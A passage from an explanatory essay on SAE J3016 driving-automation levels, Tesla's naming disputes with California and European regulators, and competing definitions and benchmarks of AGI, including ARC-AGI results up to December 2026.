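SAE relies on intent because it doesn't believe that any set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. Level 4, for example, depends on what happens in every failure that calls for a fallback, including failures too rare to show up in testing. People also need to know their role before they set off. If the level depended on performance, a driver might find out only after a crash that they should have been watching the road.

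The levels also aren't safety ratings. SAE states that they imply no judgement about how well a system performs. *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), a blog post, argues that a vehicle that meets only the minimum requirements for Level 2 or 3 is unlikely to be safe in practice. For instance, J3016 doesn't require a Level 2 car to check whether its driver is paying attention.

A higher number doesn't necessarily mean better technology either. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades because barriers keep almost everything unpredictable out of their way. A Level 3 feature that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

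For these reasons, SAE calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning the numbers are names, not a ranking. It also rules out fractional levels such as 2.5, and Wendling rejects the unofficial "Level 2-Plus" because "there are no in-betweens". Kim and colleagues observe that people treat the levels as a ranking anyway, and an article in Technology and Society describes them as a "six-rung ladder".

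SAE is partly to blame for this. It numbered the levels from 0 to 5 and named the top four partial, conditional, high and full. In its account of the levels' origin, it even lists a "step-wise progression" among its improvements to an earlier German scheme. Calling the levels "nominal" also overstates the case, because they do have an order. The system takes over more of the person's job at each step up to Level 4, and Level 5 removes the restrictions on where it can do that job. More accurately, the levels rank how much of the driving a feature does, but not how well.

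### Revisions since 2014

Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute published its levels of driving automation in 2013. SAE largely adopted them, adding a sixth level for full automation and supporting terms such as the dynamic driving task. SAE initially classed the resulting document, J3016, as an information report (In Compliance Magazine, *SAE Publishes New J3016 Information Report*). The first version used "driving mode" for what is now called the operational design domain. SAE later advised against the earlier term because it leaves out many of the relevant conditions.

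By September 2016 J3016 had become a recommended practice. The scope of SAE International's 2016 version states that levels apply to features while they are on, that the design determines the roles, not the driver's actual behaviour, and that momentary safety systems are excluded. SAE also released the first version of its public chart that year.

In June 2018, SAE International revised J3016 to expand its discussion of often misunderstood concepts. The scope now refers to the human "user" instead of the "driver", which suits a scheme in which that person may be a passenger. The 2018 version defines roles by who performs the fallback as well as by who drives. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the document's tenth anniversary, describes this broader shift from technical vocabulary towards human roles.

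SAE prepared the April 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The new edition clarified the difference between Levels 3 and 4, distinguished remote driving from remote assistance, and removed some American jargon. It also changed the rules for vehicles built to run without a driver. SAE calls these "ADS-dedicated vehicles", where ADS stands for automated driving system, its term for Levels 3 to 5. In the 2018 version, they had to be Level 4 or 5. The 2021 edition also allows Level 3 if a remote person is ready to take over.

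No later edition has been published. As of September 2026, the British standards body BSI still listed ISO's equivalent of the SAE text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as current but under review. Work on a replacement began in August 2023, according to a project page from DIN, the German standards institute.

Dated editions are useful only if people say which one they mean. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025) refers readers to "the current version" of J3016, so its meaning can change whenever SAE revises the levels. That may suit engineers who want to stay up to date, but it could be a serious mistake in a law or contract. If a 2020 permit for "ADS-dedicated vehicles" had relied on the current version of J3016, it would have started to cover some Level 3 vehicles in 2021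 without anyone amending it.

### The words SAE advises against

SAE discourages the term "self-driving" because people use it to mean at least three things: a car with no driver present, a car in which no person is performing the driving task, and a car whose system performs any part of that task. By the third definition, even ordinary adaptive cruise control would make a car self-driving.

"Autonomous" has similar problems. Robotics researchers used it for systems that make decisions independently. But many automated vehicles may depend on outside communication, and even the most advanced ones follow their users' commands. Some people reserve the word for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some US states have defined it in law as roughly Level 3 and above. SAE also advises against "unmanned" and "robotic", and says "fully automated" is incorrect for a taxi confined to one city.

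These objections are sound, but the recommended replacements are hard to use. Few people will ever say "Level 2 driving automation system-engaged vehicle", and even SAE's own staff have trouble following the advice. *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (SAE International, 2019), an article about a chart meant to make the levels clearer to consumers, describes Level 5 as "full vehicle autonomy".

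### Strengths and weaknesses as a definition

J3016's best feature is that it defines levels by role. A person in the driver's seat mostly needs to know whether they must watch the road and whether they might have to take over, and they can learn both from the level. The levels don't depend on whether the car uses cameras or radar, so new technology doesn't make them obsolete. Because the definitions use only a few questions, people who disagree about a level can usually find the question on which they differ.

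But the level alone leaves out important information. Valet parking in one garage and a taxi service across a large city can both be Level 4. SAE says it combined the division of roles and the operating conditions into one scale for simplicity, and that an accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 has to give both. Kim and colleagues propose separating roles from operating conditions in any future scheme, though they concede that a clearly better scheme is difficult to design. Their evidence comes mainly from a workshop with seven experts in Europe, but the problem is clear from SAE's document itself. A simpler remedy would be to treat any claim of "Level 4" that omits the operating conditions as incomplete.

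The document's intended audience is also unclear. Wendling says it is an engineering standard and "not really aimed at the general public", yet one of its stated principles is to be useful in law, media and public discourse. The public mostly sees the chart, and Wendling admits that the committee found no way to show object and event detection and response on it. This is a serious gap, because that task separates Level 2 from Level 3.

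The biggest opportunity for misuse comes from letting the manufacturer assign the level. In the terms used earlier for milestone definitions, the manufacturer is the adjudicator of its own claim, and no test could overrule it. Wendling argues that a company that passed off a Level 2 feature as Level 3 would risk serious liability and that its competitors would probably expose it. These risks deter companies from claiming too high a level, since people would stop watching the road and some would crash. The same risks do much less to deter companies from claiming too low a level to avoid regulation. Buyers may also struggle to find out which level the manufacturer assigned. Kim and colleagues examined owners' manuals for several Level 2 systems and found that the manuals used product names instead of the levels.

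The levels also do badly on the clairvoyance test. Someone who could see every future trip a car would make might still not know its level, because they would also need to know what its designers intended. The question of whether a Level 4 taxi will operate in London by 2028 could therefore resolve "yes" because of a prototype with a safety driver. A better question is whether a company will carry paying passengers there by then with no safety driver on board and nobody driving remotely. Any passenger could confirm that there was no safety driver, but checking that nobody was driving remotely would still require records from the control centre.

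## How the driving levels are misused, and the rules on product names

Because SAE doesn't police its levels, companies can misuse them. Some invent levels that aren't in the standard. Others give a product a name that implies a higher level than it has. A company can also tell buyers that its product is close to driverless while telling regulators that it is Level 2, which spares it the permits and reports that higher levels require.

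### Invented grades

Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, uses the term "Level 2+", and Mercedes-Benz calls its MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO a "Level 2++" system. The Autopian's *PSA*, an article on a site for car enthusiasts, objects that these terms turn a division of roles between driver and car into a measure of sophistication. The article compares the label to calling a bright six-year-old a "Kid++", because the child still needs a babysitter, just as a Level 2 car still needs a driver who watches the road.

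Mercedes began promoting this system as it dropped its Level 3 one. A customer who switches to the new one therefore has to start watching the road again. The new system may be more useful overall, but the plus signs don't indicate this added duty.

The people who coined these terms may have had a good reason. According to a reader commenting on the article, the industry had no agreed word for Level 2 systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. By this account, "Level 2+" came to mean a hands-free system limited to certain stretches of road, and "Level 2++" one that also works elsewhere. If so, the plus signs describe operating conditions, which SAE wants companies to give alongside the level anyway. "Level 2, hands-free on motorways and in cities" would give those conditions without suggesting that the car is almost Level 3. Since SAE doesn't define the plus signs, nobody can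 show that a company has used them wrongly. Another reader complains that the Chinese carmaker Chery advertises a "Level 2.5".

### Names that imply a higher level

Many buyers see only a product name, never a level. Kim and colleagues cite research in which drivers felt less responsible for driving safely when a system's name contained "auto" or "automatic" instead of "assist". They also cite a finding that 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, although no Level 3 car had reached the European market at the time.

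The second figure makes one defence of the product names harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that the names caused the mistake, since people also hear about self-driving cars from the news and from carmakers' predictions. Elon Musk made that defence in a 2020 interview quoted by The Drive. He called it "idiotic" to object to the name Autopilot, because new owners don't instantly trust a car to drive itself on the strength of its name. That may be true of their first trip, but the research on "auto" and "assist" concerns a subtler problem, in which drivers know roughly what the system does but feel a little less responsible than they should.

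### One product, two descriptions

California requires companies to hold a permit before they test or deploy autonomous vehicles on its public roads. Companies with a testing permit must also report how often the system disengages and a person takes over. Level 2 features are exempt from both requirements, which gives companies a reason to classify a system as Level 2. Streetsblog USA described this as the "level two loophole".

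Tesla's letters to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) illustrate this. In 2020 selected customers began trying City Streets, a Full Self-Driving feature that steered and controlled the car on urban roads. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reports that Tesla was charging $10,000 for the Full Self-Driving package while Musk told investors that the technology would turn Teslas into money-earning robotaxis. The DMV had been asking about the software since late 2019, and reminded Tesla that it had no permit to deploy autonomous vehicles.

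Eric Williams, a Tesla lawyer, replied that City Streets "continues to firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability", according to Zeus News' *Tesla Admits Current 'Full Self-Driving Beta' Will Always Be a Level 2*. In a November 2020 letter, Tesla listed what the software could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather and unmapped roads. Electrek's *Tesla's communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released* quotes a December letter in which Williams wrote that even the final release would be Level 2. Tesla did not expect improvements that would make the system responsible for the whole driving task.

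Meanwhile, Musk was predicting Level 5 by the end of 2021. DMV officials asked Tesla about this on a call in March 2021, and the agency later released an official's notes in response to a records request (California DMV (2021)). According to the notes, the Tesla engineer CJ Moore said that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality" and that Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement. Moore also said that Tesla could not move to a higher level until drivers had to intervene only about once every one or two million miles. The 824 cars in the pilot, 753 of them driven by employees, had covered just over 153,000 miles in total, less than a sixth of the one million miles in Moore's lower figure.

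In its April reply, the DMV acknowledged Tesla's "other public messaging" about full automation, but noted Tesla's assurance that City Streets was Level 2 and that the company would seek permits for anything at Level 3 or above. The agency allowed Tesla to continue expanding the pilot and asked it to communicate clearly with the public, since misunderstandings about the technology "can have tragic consequences".

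Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, argued in Robohub's *California's AV testing rules apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2022) that "Level 2" only partly described Tesla's Full Self-Driving. He distinguishes a system's functional level, what its developer thinks it can do now, from its aspirational level, what the developer hopes it will eventually do. Full Self-Driving was functionally Level 2 because it needed an attentive driver. But its name implied a higher goal, the word "beta" indicated that development was unfinished, and Tesla instructed its customers to supervise the software much as a professional test driver would. In Smith's view, Tesla was testing an automated driving system on public roads and should have followed California's testing rules.

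SAE's position that a prototype takes the level of the finished feature seems to support him. But it didn't bind the DMV because, as Smith points out, the state's regulations referred to an earlier edition of J3016, which did not yet contain the sentence about prototypes.

The DMV judged the system by its performance instead. After several demonstrations and advice from experts at UC Berkeley, the agency concluded that the system was Level 2. DMV director Steve Gordon explained in a letter, quoted in TechYes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter*, that in a November 2020 demonstration the car "could not safely complete the entire task of driving on its own". But most prototypes would fail this test, which is why they have safety drivers and why California has rules for testing them.

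Tesla had a reasonable reply to Smith. It had told the DMV in writing that the finished City Streets feature would be Level 2, and if this was the design intent, the feature wasn't a prototype of anything higher. Electrek similarly saw no contradiction at the time, because Tesla could add a separate Level 5 feature to the package later, though it also thought Tesla was "actively trying to avoid being regulated". But Tesla had expressed a different intent to the people who paid $10,000, and J3016 offers no way to choose between the two.

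The choice affected reporting. Tesla told the DMV that it tracked every failure or deactivation in the pilot, events that Moore called "disengagements", but it did not share the records. Companies with testing permits have to report such events to the state.

### The California case

In May 2021, Tesla began the advertising that led to a case against it. On its website, it advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and said the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". That describes at least Level 4, but five months earlier Tesla had told the DMV that it was working on Level 2.

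The DMV investigated and filed formal accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences in November 2023, according to the timeline in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (California DMV, 2025). Newspapers had reported accusations more than a year earlier. In August 2022, The Washington Times (2022) reported the agency's response to an obvious defence, that Tesla also told buyers to supervise the car. The DMV said this disclaimer contradicted the misleading labels and did "not cure the violation".

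Tesla's first defence was that the DMV had waited too long to act. In a filing reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), the company argued that the agency had known about the name Autopilot since 2014 and about Full Self-Driving Capability since 2016. It also claimed that the case violated its right to free speech. In June 2024, an administrative judge refused to dismiss the case but did not decide who was right, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024).

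At the July 2025 hearing, Tesla argued that no reasonable person would take "Full Self-Driving" to mean that the car fully drove itself, according to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*. Tesla described the sentence about trips with no action required as a statement of future intent.

The judge disagreed on both points. The judge found that "Autopilot" was misleading because of its ambiguity, which also left Tesla able to deny that it was misleading. The name was not plainly false, since aircraft with autopilots still need pilots, but a reasonable person could conclude that a car on Autopilot didn't need their constant attention. The judge called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The sentence about trips was in the present tense, so it could not be a promise about the future. The judge also considered surveys that asked people who had seen Tesla's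 claims whether the car could drive itself.

The proposed decision, issued in November 2025, would have suspended both of Tesla's California licences for 30 days, a penalty Tesla called "draconian". The judge saw no reason to expect the company to stop without a suspension, but declined to order compensation for buyers because the case had not established how much money anyone had lost. On 16 December 2025, the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name Autopilot or have its dealer licence suspended.

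Tesla met the deadline. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (17 February 2026) confirms that Tesla had stopped using the word Autopilot to market its cars in California. Complying may not have hurt Tesla much. In January it had discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada, which gave owners who wanted more assistance a reason to buy Full Self-Driving. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing* describes how Tesla then replaced that package's $8,000 purchase price with a $99 monthly subscription.

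So Tesla dropped the name that the judge found merely ambiguous but kept most of the one the judge found plainly false. It had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the DMV filed its accusations, and the agency accepted the bracketed word as a sufficient clarification. That decision is hard to reconcile with the DMV's earlier view that a disclaimer can't cure a misleading label. Because "Supervised" is part of the name, buyers at least see it alongside the claim. But it still contradicts "Full", and people who shorten the name usually leave it out.

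Tesla complied and sued in the same month, asking a Los Angeles court to vacate the order. *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Tesla considers the order "deeply flawed". The company objects that the DMV called no consumers as witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor, according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026). Tesla also argues that nobody can buy or use the features without encountering warnings that the car isn't autonomous, as heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports.

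The lack of consumer witnesses is a fair point, although the judge did have the surveys. The point about warnings is weaker, because a warning at purchase comes after the name has attracted the customer, and it doesn't help a passenger or second-hand buyer who knows only the name.

Buyers have had less success in court than the DMV. Their lawsuit concerns a related claim on Tesla's website, that cars sold from October 2016 onwards had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. In August 2025 the federal judge Rita Lin allowed thousands of Californians to sue together. She reasoned that almost everyone who spent thousands of dollars on a self-driving package had probably read Tesla's site, because it was the main source of detailed information about the packages (quoted in Tushnet, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, 2025). On 16 October 2026 a three-judge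 appeals panel threw out her order because the buyers could not show that all of them had seen the statement (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The panel did not decide whether the statement was false, and the buyers have since asked the full appeals court to reconsider (Law360, *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

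The ruling leaves a gap because few individual buyers would pay for a lawsuit of this size over one software package. A claim that spreads through videos, news reports and conversation is also especially hard to trace to a single page that every buyer read.

### Europe gets a different name

German officials had objected to Tesla's names for a decade. *Germany tells Tesla to stop using 'misleading' Autopilot term* (BetaNews) reports that transport minister Alexander Dobrindt demanded that Tesla stop using the word Autopilot in its advertising. Tesla kept using it. In 2020 a German judge banned Tesla from advertising its driver assistance in ways that implied the cars were autonomous. *Tesla Reportedly Wins Autopilot & FSD Marketing Lawsuit In Germany* (Loveday, 2022) reported that Tesla had won against a competition watchdog that wanted to ban the name.

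Tesla gave way once it needed regulators' approval. In April 2026, Dutch regulators approved a more restrictive version of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) than the American one and stated that a vehicle with it "is not self-driving". Seven other EU countries then recognised the approval, but use across the whole EU requires the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, so Germany's support mattered a great deal.

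On 6 October 2026, Germany's transport ministry published an account of its September talks with Tesla. Nedelea summarises it in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. The ministry considered the system's name misleading, and Tesla offered to call it "Tesla Assisted Driving" to make clear that drivers remained fully responsible. The two sides also settled technical and liability questions, including a cap on speeding at 10% above the limit. The minister, Steffen Bilger, called for prompt approval across the EU.

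Tesla changed the name on its European websites and in its online owner's manuals within days, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Drops 'Full Self-Driving' Name For 'Assisted Driving' In Europe*. The change extended to the UK, according to TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe*. The EU vote moved from October to December. Tesla kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its American website, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

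The European and American versions differ in some ways, such as how far they may exceed the speed limit, but both are Level 2. Since the person's role is the same in both, the different names reflect what regulators were able to demand. California threatened to take away a licence after years of litigation. European governments could withhold an approval that Tesla wanted immediately, and they got the clearer name without a trial.

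### Would simpler categories help?

Better official terms might leave less room for misleading names. Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, from MIT and Consumer Reports, tested this idea in an online survey in July 2018. *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation* compares SAE's six categories with six that the researchers wrote in plainer language. They recruited people through online notices and the websites of two transport research groups, and analysed 292 responses from licensed drivers who owned a vehicle and drove regularly. Of these drivers, 181 saw the new terms and 111 saw SAE's. The average age was a little over 60.

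For each category, participants read the term with its definition and imagined a car that had the technology. They ticked the tasks they would perform themselves. The options were braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the surroundings, responding in an emergency, and "none of the above". They got one point for each task they correctly ticked or left blank, for a maximum of four. The researchers tried three sets of new names and used the one with the most accurate answers for the comparison with SAE.

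| SAE's term | Plainer term | Which produced more accurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| No Driving Automation (Level 0) | Intervention Technology | SAE's |
| Driver Assistance (Level 1) | Assisted Driving | Plainer term |
| Partial Driving Automation (Level 2) | Supervised Driving | No significant difference |
| Conditional Driving Automation (Level 3) | Self-Driving Test Vehicle | Plainer term |
| High Driving Automation (Level 4) | Conditional Self-Driving | SAE's |
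| Full Driving Automation (Level 5) | Driverless | No significant difference |

The plainer terms therefore did better in two cases, did worse in two and made no clear difference in two, even though the comparison favoured them by using their best-scoring names. One of the two better results is also doubtful, because the researchers defined a "self-driving test vehicle" as one that a professional supervises for testing, which is a different role from a Level 3 driver's. A better score on that question doesn't show that people understood Level 3.

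The average score was 2.77 out of 4. Someone who ticked the four tasks at random would average 2, so people had learned something from the definitions, but not much. With "Conditional Self-Driving" they averaged 1.62, worse than random. The wording of the question may explain part of this result. The intended answer was presumably that they would do nothing while the system drove. But the definition limited the system to certain conditions, such as motorways, so someone could sensibly tick "steer" because they would have to steer everywhere else.

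"Supervised Driving" is the most relevant category for the products on sale now, and it scored only about 2.6. Under its definition, the technology monitors the road while a human supervises the technology, which makes it unclear who is supposed to watch the road. The participants had chosen to take a survey on the subject and were given a definition, so car buyers who see only a product name may well do worse.

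People did best with the categories near the two ends of the scale, so Seppelt and colleagues suggested telling consumers only whether they are "driving" or "riding". These labels make it clear that a person using Level 2 is driving. They work less well for Level 3, where a person who is "riding" may have to drive again within seconds.

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, has proposed four categories that keep this distinction. In an *assistive* car, the person drives and the car helps. In a *supervised* car, the system steers and controls the speed while the person watches the road. In an *automated* car, the person can look away from the road. An *autonomous* car needs no human driver. The categories have no numbers, so sellers can't add a plus sign or a decimal point to suggest that a product is nearly in the next one. But "automated"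 and "autonomous" sound alike, and confusing them could lead someone to leave the driver's seat of a car that still needs a driver.

Defenders of J3016 reply that SAE wrote it for engineers. That is a good reason for engineers to keep using the levels, but it doesn't settle how to label cars for buyers. Consumer terms can exist alongside the engineering levels. Euro NCAP, which crash-tests cars for European consumers, already uses the terms assisted, automated and autonomous driving, and so does the German institute whose work SAE adapted for its levels.

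Companies can misuse new terms as easily as the old ones, though. Tesla's American product name, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", already combines Koopman's word "supervised" with a phrase that contradicts it.

### Rules on the words themselves

J3016 defined Level 2 clearly throughout these disputes, and Tesla called its product Level 2 in its letters to the DMV. This did not protect the public meaning of "self-driving". A precise standard protects a word's public meaning only if someone with power over sellers polices how they use the word. Governments have tried several ways to do this.

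| Rule | What it restricts | How it applies |
|---|---|---|
| General law on deceptive advertising | Any misleading claim | Case by case, after the advertising has appeared |
| California's 2022 statute | Names and marketing that make a Level 2 feature seem autonomous | Judged by what a reasonable person would believe |
| China's 2025 limits | Terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertising for driver assistance | Officials can check the wording directly |
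| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Protected terms, and other marketing likely to confuse people | Only authorised vehicles may use protected terms |

General deception law can apply to any wording, including terms nobody thought of when the law was passed, but it is slow. The DMV confirmed that Tesla had complied nearly five years after the company's advertising campaign began, and Tesla sold cars under the disputed names for most of that time.

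In 2022, while the DMV case was under way, the California legislature passed a law that bars carmakers and dealers from naming or describing a Level 2 feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think it makes the car autonomous. The law took effect in January 2023. A carmaker that tells the DMV its product is Level 2 to avoid needing a permit also establishes that the naming rule applies to that product. Carmakers can still argue about what a reasonable person would believe, and Tesla continues to sell "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the state.

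In April 2025, a few weeks after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car with driver assistance, China's industry ministry met carmakers and told them not to use terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" when advertising such features. An official can enforce this by reading the advertisement, without any evidence about what buyers believed. But sellers can switch to terms that aren't on the list, such as "Level 2++". A list like this would also face more resistance in the United States, where the Constitution protects truthful advertising but not misleading advertising. A company could challenge the ban on a word by arguing that its own use was accurate.

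UK law allows the government to reserve certain terms for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving, and makes it an offence to use them for other vehicles. It is also an offence to market a vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself, so a seller gains little by inventing a new term.

The Act also deals with J3016's reliance on intent. To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must have a feature that its maker intends to work without a person monitoring the road, and it must actually be able to travel that way safely and legally, so the maker's description is not enough. The term "self-driving" has a definition, someone other than the manufacturer decides whether a vehicle meets it, and there is a penalty for misuse. But the Act is taking effect slowly. Parliament passed it in May 2024, the government consulted in 2025 on which terms to protect,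 and it planned to have the whole Act in operation only in the second half of 2027.

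## Definitions and levels proposed for AGI and AI agents

SAE's engineers graded driving, a task most adults roughly understand. General intelligence has no equivalent agreed task, so anyone who defines AGI must first choose what to measure. The main proposals measure a system's ability to do paid work, its rank among people, its scores on psychological tests, or how efficiently it learns. A system can do well by one measure and badly by another, which helps explain why well-informed people disagree about whether a model is AGI.

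### Paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Many people care about AGI mainly because of what it could do to jobs, and this definition is based directly on the ability to do people's work.

To judge whether a system meets the charter's definition, someone would have to list the kinds of work, decide which ones the system does better than people, and add up the results. Suppose a system outperforms people in 55 of 100 occupations, and that these occupations employ 35% of workers and pay 48% of wages. The system does "most" work if we count occupations, but not if we count workers or wages. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a comparison of AGI definitions, Aguilera Briones (2026) adds that the charter does not specify requirements for quality, supervision, cost or time.

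The list of valuable work also changes as AI improves. If machines translate documents for almost nothing, translation stops being worth much, and the work that stays valuable is increasingly work machines can't do. A system could therefore keep improving without ever reaching the threshold. Some forecasters avoid this problem by asking whether AI could do more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025.

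Their question is also about what AI *could* do, whether or not employers use it. The charter doesn't clearly separate capability from adoption, and the two can be decades apart. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform people at every task. In the survey a year earlier, the gap was more than a century.

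The charter does not specify who decides whether AGI has been achieved. OpenAI can announce that decision itself and can also change the definition, and it may have reasons to want AGI declared early or late.

### Rank among people

In November 2023, Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris published *Levels of AGI*, which proposes a scale for comparing a system's performance with people's. The researchers included Allan Dafoe, whose conditions for a good indicator appeared earlier. They hoped the scale would provide a common language, as the levels of driving automation had.

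| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The scale grades narrow and general systems separately. Stockfish, a chess program, is superhuman but narrow. A general system has to reach the required performance on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and her colleagues placed ChatGPT and Google's own Bard at "Emerging AGI". No public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level they thought came closest to what earlier writers had meant by AGI.

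A system's level depends heavily on who counts as skilled. A system might translate French better than 95% of adults who studied it at school but only 30% of professional translators. It would be Expert by the first comparison and below Competent by the second. The paper also describes what a suitable set of tests should look like but doesn't supply one, so whoever builds the tests will largely determine the level.

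J3016 and DeepMind's levels both run from 0 to 5, but J3016 describes how tasks are divided between the driver and the system, whereas DeepMind's levels rank performance. A higher DeepMind level therefore means better performance, but a single general level hides uneven abilities, such as those of a system that proves theorems better than anyone alive but forgets each conversation when it ends. The names are also useful to marketers. Because Level 1 is called "Emerging AGI", a company with a chatbot from 2023 could accurately advertise it as a kind of AGI.

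### Tests from psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, who warns about the dangers of advanced AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about what current AI can do. Their agreement on a definition in advance is itself an achievement.

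"A Definition of AGI" uses ten domains based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and analysing which scores tend to rise and fall together. Each domain is worth ten points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
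| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each domain divides into smaller abilities. Memory retrieval, for example, is scored with up to six points for fluency and four for not making things up. Both models scored four for fluency and zero for not making things up. One sample question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the right answer is that there was no such campaign.

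The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues describes tasks without tying them to a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, and can rephrase questions to detect memorised answers. This makes the definition hard to game by training on the test, but it also gives graders a lot of discretion, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their scores may differ.

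Critics have focused on the total score. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn nine points for speed while being unable to retain new information, and doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the score is an arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because one of its scores is zero. If GPT-5 gained one point for storing memories, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 58% and its geometric mean from 0% to 49%.

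This dispute affects claims that a model is "57% of the way to AGI" much more than it affects whether a system counts as AGI, since a system with full marks everywhere gets 100% by either method. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total can mislead and recommend reporting all ten scores.

A harder problem is that the tests may not measure the same thing in machines as in people. Psychologists can infer a lot from a short memory test because they know how its results relate to a person's other abilities. As Aguilera Briones observes, nobody has shown that those relationships hold for machines.

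It is also unclear which tools the system may use. Many AI products make up for poor long-term memory by keeping long records of a conversation or searching a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the underlying weakness. An employer might reasonably reply that an assistant who keeps good notes remembers well enough. Ten points of the score depend on this disagreement, and because AGI requires all 100, so does whether the system counts as AGI.

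### Efficiency in learning something new

François Chollet objected that developers can increase a system's skill on benchmarks with enough training data. In 2019 he proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. A chess program that needs millions of practice games may be very skilled but would not count as very intelligent. He also published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. The solver sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule, then applies the rule to a new grid.

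ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, would call a system AGI if it could learn every skill that people can, "as efficiently as a human can" (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). It designs tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each task in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two untrained members of the public. Between two and ten people tried each task, so "humans can solve 100%" doesn't mean that the average person would get full marks.

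The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner a year later scored 91.25%. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When it launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to R&D World.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup suited to the developer's model |
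|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, at launch | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, mid-2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The two columns show that the software around a model can matter as much as the model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had campaigned for this kind of change. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a standard score of 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about a quarter of Opus 5's. OpenAI then published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

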